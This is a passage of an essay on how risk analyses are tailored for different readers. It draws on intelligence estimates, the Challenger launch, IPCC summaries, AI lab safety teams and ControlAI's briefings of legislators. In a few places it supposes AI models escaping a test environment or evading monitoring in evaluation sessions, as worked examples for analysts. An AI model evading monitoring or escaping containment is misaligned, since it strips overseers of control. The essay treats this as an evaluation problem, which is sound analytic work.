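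Some of the people involved blamed the readers. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council that produced the estimate, complained that "spin and fantasy" had replaced serious discussion of it. Treverton agrees that many readers were looking for political ammunition and that no estimate can be protected from such readers. But even a well-meaning reader could have taken "nuclear weapons program" to include enrichment.

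### The extinction estimate of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was right and personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed both posts.

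Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more than 100 million people or accounts viewed Coxon's post within days. A similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI drew 6.1 million views in 2024. Lichtenberg thinks the public was more willing to listen because it had turned against data centres since then. The article also describes an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Cascades can spread both true and false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

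Within two days, three websites had conflated the claims in headlines that each differed from the original posts: *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), and *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026).

| Version | Whose view? | Probability | Period |
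|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | People building AI | None ("could") | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger's post | Hubinger's own | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Chen's headline | Coxon's | 10% | By 2030 |
| Maxwell's headline | An Anthropic researcher's | 10% | Within ten years |
| Leong's headline | Coxon's | None ("could") | By 2036 |

Chen's headline combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date, which raises the implied yearly risk from about 1% to about 2.4%. Maxwell's headline drops "more than", which turns a minimum into an estimate. Chen's article keeps the two researchers' claims separate, and Maxwell's description of the story includes Hubinger's view that current risks are low. As with the Iran estimate, people who read past the top got a more accurate account.

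Researchers and the public also tend to understand such figures differently. Inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The article compares this with a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would assume the figure came from tests and accident records, but nobody has such records for superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who has given a range of 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

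The guesses differ enormously. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The figures also refer to different events. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive.

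Some commentators concluded that the public had misunderstood. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the Interconnects newsletter, called it "useless" to estimate the chance of annihilation and feared that the episode would discredit concern about more likely harms, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure. He did credit Hubinger with naming the event clearly. The computer scientist Cal Newport took Hubinger's statement as something close to a threat. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argued that Hubinger was really talking about one narrow and avoidable kind of system, an AI agent with hacking tools and little supervision. Hubinger's post contains no such limit, so this is Newport's own theory of the danger, not a better reading of the estimate.

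Others thought the public had understood correctly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that the estimate came from the person responsible for the work and was not "an out-of-context clip". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Zeteo collected similar statements from other people at AI companies, and reported that Hinton had said on the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate.

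The second view is closer to what Hubinger meant. Hubinger did think there was a substantial chance that AI would kill everyone, and that is what most people heard. A 10% estimate is no smaller for being very uncertain, and someone who accepts it has good reason for alarm. But the public learned much less about whether to accept it. Hubinger's post gave no method or evidence, and many readers would not have known that other experts' estimates ranged from almost zero to almost certain. Lambert suspects that life inside the labs distorts people's forecasts, though he grants that these researchers have often been right about what AI would be able to do. Axios counters that lab researchers see models the public has not seen, but concedes that outsiders cannot check their warnings.

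Hubinger's figure could also seem to contradict Anthropic's system card from the week before, in which the company rated catastrophic misalignment risk as "low". The rating was for its latest models with their safeguards, while Hubinger estimated the risk from everything anyone might build in ten years. A legislator who saw both without that explanation might conclude the company was hiding something.

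Investors were reading too, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to SiliconANGLE, the investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if the company was honest, the risk "better appear on their S-1", the document US companies file before such a sale. Some critics dismissed the warning as marketing. Two more sentences in Hubinger's post would have helped most of these readers: "This is my own judgment about future systems, not a calculation or a company forecast. Other experts' estimates are far higher and far lower."

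### Retelling by people and by language models

Laboratory experiments show similar changes when people pass on a message about risk. For *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier gave one person articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. That person discussed it with a second, who discussed it with a third, and so on through ten people. The message became shorter and less accurate, and separate chains ended up with very different versions.

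Participants passed on their sense of how dangerous triclosan was more reliably than the facts about it. They shaped the message to fit what they already believed, which influenced the next person's judgment. When the researchers simulated this process on a computer, small biases tended to become more extreme, even if the original message contradicted them.

Information about frightening topics may change the most in retelling. In *Bad News Has Wings* (2018), Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills started similar chains with balanced information. The proportion of bad news rose as people retold the information, especially when the topic was one that people dread. Showing participants the original information again did not correct the bias. Human extinction is more frightening than any topic in these experiments, so a balanced briefing on it may not stay balanced as people pass it on.

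Aides and journalists should do better than these participants, because they can reread the document and may lose their jobs over a bad mistake. But professionals make such errors too. The staff of the UK's Covid inquiry turned "could have" into "has established" while condensing their own report.

Language models now write many summaries, and they tend to overgeneralise. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for summaries with broader conclusions than the originals, such as those that dropped the group a study had tested, changed "the treatment worked" to "the treatment works", or turned a finding into a recommendation. Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. Asking for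 accuracy did not solve the problem. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people.

All ten models are more than a year and a half old, so these percentages do not describe the models an aide would use in December 2026. Current models may well do better. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so greater capability is no reason to assume the problem has gone away.

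The same error would be serious in an AI risk analysis, where many findings depend on the conditions of a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, in one set of simulations, never tried to break into the surrounding security systems. A summary could shorten this to "Astra does not attack security systems", which turns the result of an exercise into a general claim about the model. Writers can make this error less likely by putting the condition inside the claim, as in "In simulations of the July exercise, Astra never tried to break in." A person or a model that copies the sentence will then usually copy the condition too.

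### Making each version safe for other readers

Writers who tailor a document usually assume they know who will read it. The Iran estimate shows how quickly that assumption can fail. A lab leader's memo may turn up in a lawsuit, a legislator's briefing in a newspaper, and a researcher's post in front of investors. Each version should therefore avoid leaving the other audiences with a materially false belief or pushing them towards a worse decision, though it doesn't have to be useful to them.

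Suppose a memo to a lab leader begins, "The risk is acceptable, so we can release on Monday." The lab leader knows that "acceptable" refers to the company's own policy and that another model will replace this one in two months. A legislator reading the same memo might think the company had decided how much danger the public should accept. An executive who buys the model might think the sentence covers every use of the model for the length of a contract.

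A safer opening, using the figures from the earlier invented example, would be: "This model meets our policy for release. We estimate a 0.3% chance of a serious incident in the two months before we replace it. We have not assessed later models or customers' own uses." This takes the lab leader a few more seconds to read, but the other two readers can see that their questions remain open.

Writers can ask who is likely to see the document and what each of those people would most want to know. If the opening seems to answer one of those questions but doesn't, the writer should narrow the claim or say what it leaves out. Writers should define any term with a special meaning, such as "critical" or "nuclear weapons program", in the sentence that uses it. Comparisons need the same care, because people are likely to repeat them without the footnotes.

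Treverton insists that the advice to imagine a hostile headline is no excuse for "pulling punches or sugarcoating bad news", anticipating the objection that it will make everything bland. A vague sentence isn't safe anyway, because readers will supply their own meaning. "More than 10%" became a news story partly because it was so clear, but replacing it with "a significant concern" would not have made it more accurate.

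Secrecy is a harder problem because a developer cannot tell the public exactly how to get past its safeguards, but a lab leader may need those details. The developer can leave them out of the public version, but the conclusion, the probability and the main reasons for doubt should be the same in the public and confidential versions. Then, if the confidential version leaks, readers will learn more about the risk but find nothing that contradicts what the developer told them.

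## How close analysts should be to the people they advise

Matching the public and confidential versions of an analysis helps only if the confidential one is frank, which depends partly on the working relationship between the analyst and the reader. An analyst who sits in a lab leader's planning meetings knows which decision is coming, what could change it and when the analysis is due. But that analyst may also depend on the leader for promotion, share the team's hopes for the model, and find it hard to write that the release should wait. An outsider can write that more easily, but may deliver the analysis too late or assess the wrong model.

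### Kent and Kendall

Intelligence officers have argued about how close analysts should be to policymakers since 1949, when Sherman Kent published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. Kent wanted analysts close enough to get guidance from policymakers, but not so close that they lost their "objectivity and integrity of judgment". According to Davis's *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, a CIA paper from September 2002, analysts who get too close lose their independence and depth of expertise, while those who stay too far away lose feedback on what would be useful. Kent thought excessive distance was the greater danger. But he also saw intelligence strictly as a service, in which analysts supply knowledge about the world and other people choose the goals and the policy.

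Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had worked in intelligence, reviewed the book that year and found Kent's analyst too passive. Kendall complained that intelligence officers treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" that they only had to read out. Leaders can change the future, so Kendall wanted analysts to tell them which parts of a situation the United States could influence. He also thought Kent's analysts would serve career planners when they should serve the politicians responsible for the result.

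Suppose a lab leader asks whether a new model might escape from its test environment. Kent's analyst would estimate the chance. Kendall's would add that removing one network connection would eliminate most of the risk, while a month's delay would barely reduce it. This second answer is more useful, and choosing findings by their effect on a decision leads to answers like it. But the analyst has to know what the leader is trying to achieve, and may come to share that goal.

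### Moving analysts closer

US agencies gradually moved towards Kendall's view. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate in the 1980s, said analysts had to be "down in the trenches with the policymakers" to provide anything relevant or timely. Doug MacEachin, who ran it from 1993 to 1995, compared the analyst to a football scout, whose job is to find weaknesses the coach can exploit, not to predict the score. The CIA lent analysts to policy departments, gave senior officials personal briefers and wrote assessments for one official or a small group.

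Davis reviews five outside reports from 1996 to 1998, which generally called for intelligence to be more useful to policymakers. One of them, from the Council on Foreign Relations, described irrelevance as arguably a bigger problem than politicisation, the distortion of analysis to please people in power. A commission set up by Congress and chaired by Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, agreed. It endorsed a remark Davis himself had made as a witness, that an analyst in no danger of being politicised "is probably not doing his job", so Davis is not neutral in this debate.

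The Brown Commission considered politicisation a real but manageable problem. Candour was central to analysts' training, and nearly every analysis was reviewed by several experts, some of whom did not know what the reader wanted to hear. A month after Davis's paper appeared, the agencies issued their estimate and white paper on Iraq. Closeness to policymakers may not have caused the errors in those documents, but the episode showed that several rounds of review can all miss the same mistake.

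Davis's practical advice is still sound. Analysts should frame a question as a policymaker would, then answer it as an analyst, looking hard at the evidence and staying open to alternatives. Readers can undermine this by asking for only one kind of alternative. Donald Rumsfeld's commission on missile threats wanted analysts to look beyond their best judgment to plausible but more menacing possibilities. That is reasonable, but someone who never asks about less menacing possibilities will get an alarming picture even if every page is accurate. Similarly, a lab leader who asks only why a worrying test result might be wrong will get a reassuring picture.

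### When leaders bend intelligence to policy

In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner studied when leaders pressure intelligence analysts, using cases from the Vietnam War to Iraq. He found that the danger of such pressure is greatest when a leader has publicly committed to a policy and faces strong opposition at home. Such a leader wants to show that the intelligence agencies agree, because the agencies' secret sources give them special authority. A leader who has not publicly committed to a policy can simply ignore unwelcome analysis.

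In 1964 the CIA's Board of National Estimates, led by Sherman Kent, doubted that the loss of South Vietnam would quickly bring down its neighbours, and President Johnson's administration took little notice. By 1967 Johnson was telling a sceptical public that the war was going well. CIA analysts thought the enemy might have about 500,000 people, but the military command insisted on a total below 300,000. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, eventually accepted an estimate that left out part-time militias.

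Rovner also considered whether organisational closeness caused politicisation, and found that it explained the cases less well. If the same holds for companies, moving a safety team to a separate department will do little once the chief executive has announced a release date. Finishing the assessment before the announcement would help more. But Rovner's evidence comes from a few national security disputes, and nobody has tested the theory on AI developers.

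Richard Betts, another political scientist, argues in *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007) that politicisation in a broad sense is unavoidable. On any disputed question, an honest finding will help one side, and the other will call it political. Betts thinks analysts should accept this and package their work for the people who will use it, as long as doing so does not corrupt the finding. Analysts can also corrupt findings themselves, by shading them against a policy they dislike. A safety researcher who wants to delay a release may be as tempted to do this as a manager who wants it to go ahead.

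### The Challenger launch

Findings can also change as they move up through an organisation. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in a booster rocket.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, and he compared NASA's estimates of the risk in an appendix to the commission's report. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that on management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. *Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss by then is 22% on the engineers'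 figure and 0.025% on management's. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

The estimates for the shuttle's main engines show that rank was not the only influence. Engineers at the manufacturer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Among these engineers, those further from the product were more pessimistic. But no main engine failure ever destroyed a shuttle, so the consultant's estimate was not necessarily the best.

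The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned NASA in a conference call about the cold. Their warning changed twice before the launch.

| Stage | Message | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's first recommendation | Do not launch with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the coldest in any earlier flight | NASA's booster managers |
| Thiokol's final recommendation | Cold is a concern, but the data are inconclusive, so launch | NASA's booster managers |
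| Report to the senior launch officials | Nothing about the warning or its reversal | The people who made the final decision |

NASA's managers had sharply challenged the first recommendation, and Thiokol asked for five minutes to discuss it privately but took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior executive then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his position. The commission concluded that the senior officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

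The engineers had also made their evidence look weaker than it was. They concentrated on flights with seal damage, and because one of those launches had been warm, temperature did not seem to explain much. When the commission looked at every flight, it found that seals had been damaged on all four launches below 65°F (18°C), but on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones. Thiokol and NASA already had these figures, and a chart of them might have been harder to dismiss.

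In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that engineers and managers gradually came to treat damage to the shuttle's seals as an acceptable risk, not that managers hid a danger they knew about. The seals had been damaged on earlier flights, but each time the damage was reviewed through the proper channels and the shuttle had come home safely. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the "normalization of deviance". Thiokol's own engineers had approved the earlier flights, so a late objection without firm data looked weak by the standards everyone had been using. NASA's booster managers thought they had settled the matter at their own level and did not need to report it further up.

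Vaughan's account fits the long record of approvals before the accident. It is less convincing about the final evening, when several engineers did not consider the risk acceptable and an executive pressured Lund. Both explanations could be partly right, but they call for different remedies. If managers conceal warnings, engineers need protection and a direct way to reach senior leaders. That won't help if everyone has grown used to a fault, because nobody will see anything to report. The organisation then needs outsiders who have not grown used to it, and a written limit set before the first exception.

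### Safety staff at AI developers

OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to model development in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the company merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was leaving at the time. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics said that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product.

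Chen's argument is essentially Kendall's, and the critics share Kent's concern about objectivity. Chen is right that a team can do little except object if it first sees a model shortly before launch, and the critics are right that whoever runs research has a stake in the answer. But staff gave the mistaken advice not to stop the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack in June, under the old structure, so the merger cannot explain it.

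A second change is in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defending the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". But on 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, printed this denial above an article based on the Financial Times report and noted that the newspaper had not withdrawn its report.

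Both sides agree that senior staff now lead the work on separate subjects, such as cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI adds that they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin argued that no single team now has a full view of the risks. Jain may still have one, but it depends on what each group tells her. The groups could easily miss a risk that combines two subjects, such as an AI agent that hacks into a biology laboratory.

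David Robinson left OpenAI at the start of October. Robinson had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson praised former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Robinson wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and enough layers of backup that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Robinson also said the "culture is broken", as Simon (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

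OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, adds that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model that same week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. So the safety staff's findings could still stop a launch after the July merger.

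Robinson's complaint is closer to Vaughan's account than to a story of concealment, because it describes capable people working at a pace that everyone around them treats as normal. OpenAI replied with a list of new controls, which do not directly address a complaint about culture. One departing employee's judgment cannot show how common the problem is, but Robinson wrote the safety reports and was well placed to see how the company used them.

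Other developers also give safety roles to people close to the product. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, who was named as the officer that month, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. Staff could report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. For its first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, in 2025, Anthropic had a separate internal team write a critical review, and METR wrote another.

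Google DeepMind described two review bodies in April 2025. Co-founder Shane Legg led the one on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chaired the one on responsibility and safety. The company's policy on severe risks also allows for review by a compliance council at Google, its parent company.

OpenAI seeks a more distant opinion from a committee of its board, Anthropic from separate reviewers inside and outside the company, and Google DeepMind from its parent company. Little public evidence shows how often any of them has changed a decision. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's committee can halt a release, and it has delayed models before. Anthropic's reviewers publish their reasoning, so the public can check it, but they cannot stop a release.

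A developer can keep its safety analysts close to a team in some ways and independent of it in others. The analysts can work beside the people who train a model while someone outside that team decides the analysts' pay and promotion. They can discuss a draft with managers but send their own conclusion directly to whoever makes the final decision, with any management reply attached. Under that arrangement, the officials who launched *Challenger* would have seen both of Thiokol's recommendations. It would have helped less in the earlier years, when the engineers themselves approved flights despite damaged seals.

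### ControlAI's briefings

Some people brief legislators because they want a particular law. ControlAI, for example, is a campaign group that wants binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Its unusually detailed account of this work, García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes meetings with more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. About a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

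García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple jobs such as help with a speech. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk, because "That is what boards are for!" Members of the Commons typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords had none.

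ControlAI approached many parliamentarians without an introduction, followed up persistently and offered a 45-minute briefing. The briefers avoided jargon, welcomed basic questions and ended by asking the parliamentarians to support the campaign publicly. One in three agreed, although people had told the group that no lawmaker would sign such a strong statement.

The briefers found out what their readers already knew, explained terms and asked about hidden assumptions, such as the one about boards. These parts of the method suit any adviser, but other parts could distort the analysis.

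The briefers open with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and show the list of Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads who signed it. García Martínez explains that a campaigner who just asserted the risk would have to prove it, whereas the list makes people take the claim seriously at once. Expert opinion is evidence for someone who cannot judge the science. But the statement includes no probability, time frame or mechanism, and signatories who agree on the priority can disagree widely about how likely extinction is. A legislator who is not told this may assume that they all think it is likely.

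García Martínez wants parliamentarians to be able to explain the issue in their own words, and offers lines such as "AI is grown, not built". This fairly summarizes how a model acquires abilities that nobody programmed. But it could also suggest that developers have little control over the result, when they choose the training data, goals, tests and safeguards. People tend to remember the gist and forget the explanation, so the line needs to be accurate without it. "Developers train these systems but cannot fully explain how they work" is duller but harder to misread.

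The briefers cite a YouGov survey that ControlAI commissioned, in which 87% of people in the UK supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. That result is relevant to someone who answers to voters, but a briefing should present it as evidence of public opinion, not of how dangerous AI is.

ControlAI asks the people it briefs for their support, and treats signatures as the most important sign of a successful meeting. García Martínez advises briefers to keep about 80% of a pitch fixed and adjust the rest according to what listeners respond to. Over many meetings, this will favour the most persuasive version of the pitch, even if it isn't the most accurate. OpenAI had a similar problem when it trained GPT-4o on users' approval.

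In a later assessment of the campaign, lgonza and a co-author describe its statement as "recognising AI extinction risk". But the text that parliamentarians sign says only that prominent people "have stated" that the risk should be a priority, so someone could sign it without believing that AI might cause extinction. The next part says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", which is stronger than the evidence supports. "Could" would be easier to defend.

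By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, after more than 160 meetings. According to lgonza and the co-author, who declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a group that works with ControlAI, about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The rate was previously one in three, and the rise could reflect a better pitch, greater public concern or a different way of counting.

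Sign-ups show how many parliamentarians were persuaded, but not how well they understood the argument. Neither account reports testing what parliamentarians could explain afterwards, how likely they thought a catastrophe was, or whether they knew the main objections. A parliamentarian may have signed after grasping the argument or because the list of names was impressive, and one who declined may have understood the argument but preferred a different policy.

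### Advocacy and neutral advice

The first argument for blunt advocacy is that advocates must compete for legislators' attention. lgonza and the co-author count more than 530 meetings between UK ministers and the AI industry on AI policy while the campaign was running. In the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. A balanced paper from a small charity could easily go unread in those conditions, and several parliamentarians told García Martínez that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. The campaign had visible results too. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026, and in March a cross-party group in the Commons proposed an amendment that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI is also open about what it wants, so listeners can allow for that when judging its arguments.

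In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr, who studies science policy, makes the best-known case for another role, the honest broker, who sets out the range of options and what each would do. An issue advocate instead tries to narrow a decision-maker's choices to one. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado, when everyone wants to survive and mainly needs to know where it is, with the abortion debate, which more facts are unlikely to settle because people disagree about values.

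AI policy has elements of both. Nobody wants a catastrophe, but people disagree about how much growth, privacy or commercial freedom to give up to make one less likely. An honest broker would therefore give a legislator a range of options, including reporting duties, audits, liability, licensing and leaving the law unchanged, with the likely benefits and drawbacks of each. Pielke thinks groups with varied views often do this better than individuals. But a committee that needs a year to agree on the options will be too late for a vote next month, and a long list may help a legislator who would prefer to do nothing.

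Pielke accepts open advocacy as legitimate in a democracy. He worries more about "stealth issue advocacy", in which someone presents a political preference as if the science required it. ControlAI's briefings are fairly safe from that charge because they end with an explicit request. A developer's risk report is more open to the charge because it reads as a technical document even though its publisher wants to sell the model. The *Reactor Safety Study* had the same problem because the agency that commissioned it also promoted nuclear power.

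The philosopher Heather Douglas argues, in work including *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), that no advice can be completely free of values. Scientists must decide how much evidence is enough to make a claim, and the answer depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. One of Douglas's examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Someone who worries more about missing a poison than about needless regulation will count more of the borderline slides as tumours.

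Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, had answered an earlier version of this argument in 1956. Jeffrey wrote that scientists need not accept or reject a claim, because they can state its probability and let other people decide what to do. This is a good reason to give decision-makers estimates instead of verdicts such as "safe". But giving estimates does not remove the problem, because the scientist classifies the slides before calculating any probability.

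AI evaluators face the same choice. Suppose a model tries to evade monitoring in 10 of 1,000 test sessions and behaves ambiguously in 30 more. The evasion rate is 1% if the evaluator counts only the clear attempts and 4% if the ambiguous sessions are included. Reporting both rates, with a few examples of the ambiguous behaviour, lets the reader see how much the rate depends on that judgment.

Douglas argues that values may influence how much evidence an analyst demands but must not take the place of evidence. An analyst may reasonably count borderline sessions because a missed warning could be disastrous. It would be dishonest, however, to count plainly harmless sessions in order to raise the rate and help pass a bill. The same rule applies to a campaigner who wants that bill and to a developer who wants to avoid it.

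## Testing whether a tailored version is faithful

A writer can follow that rule and still mislead people by accident. A team can look for such mistakes with five checks. It can trace each sentence to the full analysis, ask the original analysts to approve the text, compare the versions, ask a few readers what they understood, and later score the predictions. The checks are in this order because the first ones take little effort and the last has to wait for events.

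### Tracing each sentence

Someone other than the writer takes each sentence of the short version and looks for a passage in the full analysis that supports it. The two have to match in strength as well as subject, so the checker compares the probability, the period, the group and any conditions. A sentence without a matching passage may be arithmetic, the writer's own inference or a mistake. The checker then goes through the main conclusions and caveats of the full analysis to see which are missing from the short version.

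The forward trace would have caught the UK Covid inquiry's phrase "has established", and the backward trace would have caught the dissents missing from the 2002 white paper on Iraq. The evidence for tracing comes from cases like these, not trials. Tracing a one-page summary probably takes under an hour. A language model could do a first pass, but a person should confirm the matches because models tend to overgeneralise.

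Outsiders can trace a claim only as far as the published evidence goes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

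### Approval by the original analysts

The people who did the analysis can spot errors that tracing misses, such as a technical term used in the wrong sense. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September and wrote the first draft of the summary in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic could edit the draft, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). In November, METR (2026) reported the same arrangement for Claude Mythos 5.2. METR's final approval is important because a developer with the last word could change the emphasis after the analysts' last review.

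Approval is more burdensome than tracing because it takes up the analysts' time, can delay the briefing and lets them put back every caveat the writer cut. There is also little evidence about its benefits. The National Academies committee found no evidence on how US intelligence agencies' intensive review and approval affect readers' understanding, and it heard concerns about too many people editing a document. Approval may also miss a distortion, since even the officer in charge of the Iraq white paper saw the loss of "we judge" as a matter of style.

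### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, combines tracing with an unusually demanding approval process. Scientists write a long report and a draft summary for policymakers. Most statements in the summary end with the numbers of the report sections that support them. Government delegates then meet the authors and review the summary sentence by sentence. Every government must accept the wording, and the authors must confirm that it is consistent with the full report. The meeting usually takes about a week, and the one in March 2023 ran two days over.

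Critics argue that governments use their veto to weaken the summary. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly after a meeting in Berlin in April 2014. Delegates had cut almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject, removing any sentence that made even one government uncomfortable. Governments also removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The evidence remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

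Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts with final versions. Government review and approval usually made the summaries longer, by 17–53% in recent assessments, but politically sensitive passages on which governments could not agree shrank. In the one summary the researchers followed through every stage, the authors made most of the changes before the final meeting, mainly for clarity and rigour. Stavins's experience therefore seems real but untypical. However, a longer text can still be weaker, and the sensitive passages may be the ones policymakers most need.

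This effort gives governments a text they have all accepted and cannot easily dismiss later. An AI developer that approves a summary of its own risks has a similar incentive to cut embarrassing sentences, but no other party is involved in the approval to resist the cuts.

Unlike the IPCC's process, the one behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gave no government a veto over the wording. More than 100 experts contributed, and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and several international organisations advised, but the independent experts kept control of the content. They published a separate extended summary for policymakers alongside the full report of February 2026. This process protects the findings better than the IPCC's and is much faster, but governments can more easily ignore a summary whose wording they never agreed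 to. Neither process seems to routinely test how policymakers interpret the summary.

### Comparing the versions

One check is to compare the versions side by side and look for different answers to the same question. Versions may include different findings, but they should not disagree about the event, the probability, the period or the strength of the evidence. The Senate committee found the changes to the Iraq estimate this way, but nearly two years too late. Comparing three short versions takes perhaps an hour, though it can't reveal an error they all share.

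Some apparent contradictions come from differences in date. METR's summary for Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, four days after its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, but contains observations from 23 September. METR had much more internal information for the assessment, where the same model appears as "Model 3 Early". An executive with one document and a legislator with the other could easily think METR had changed its mind within a week. METR prevents this by giving the date of its observations and directing readers to the fuller assessment.

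### Asking readers what they understood

A manipulation check, which Fischhoff recommends to intelligence analysts, tests whether people interpreted information as its author intended. The team gives the short version, with no extra explanation, to a few people like the intended reader and asks them to say in their own words what it means and what they would do next. The team then compares their answers with the full analysis.

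Fischhoff lists six things to measure: whether readers remember the content, interpret it as intended, can draw valid inferences from it, can make better predictions, know how far to trust it, and hold coherent beliefs. Readers can also think aloud while reading, which may reveal interpretations the writer didn't anticipate. In back translation, which the National Academies committee also suggests, an independent analyst tries to reconstruct the original analysis from a reader's account of it.

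Readers can go wrong where the writer least expects it. In the late 1970s the US National Weather Service met resistance to its rain forecasts, and researchers found that people had no trouble with the percentages. They were unsure whether "a 70% chance of rain" meant rain for 70% of the time, over 70% of the area, or a 70% chance of any measurable rain. (It meant the last.)

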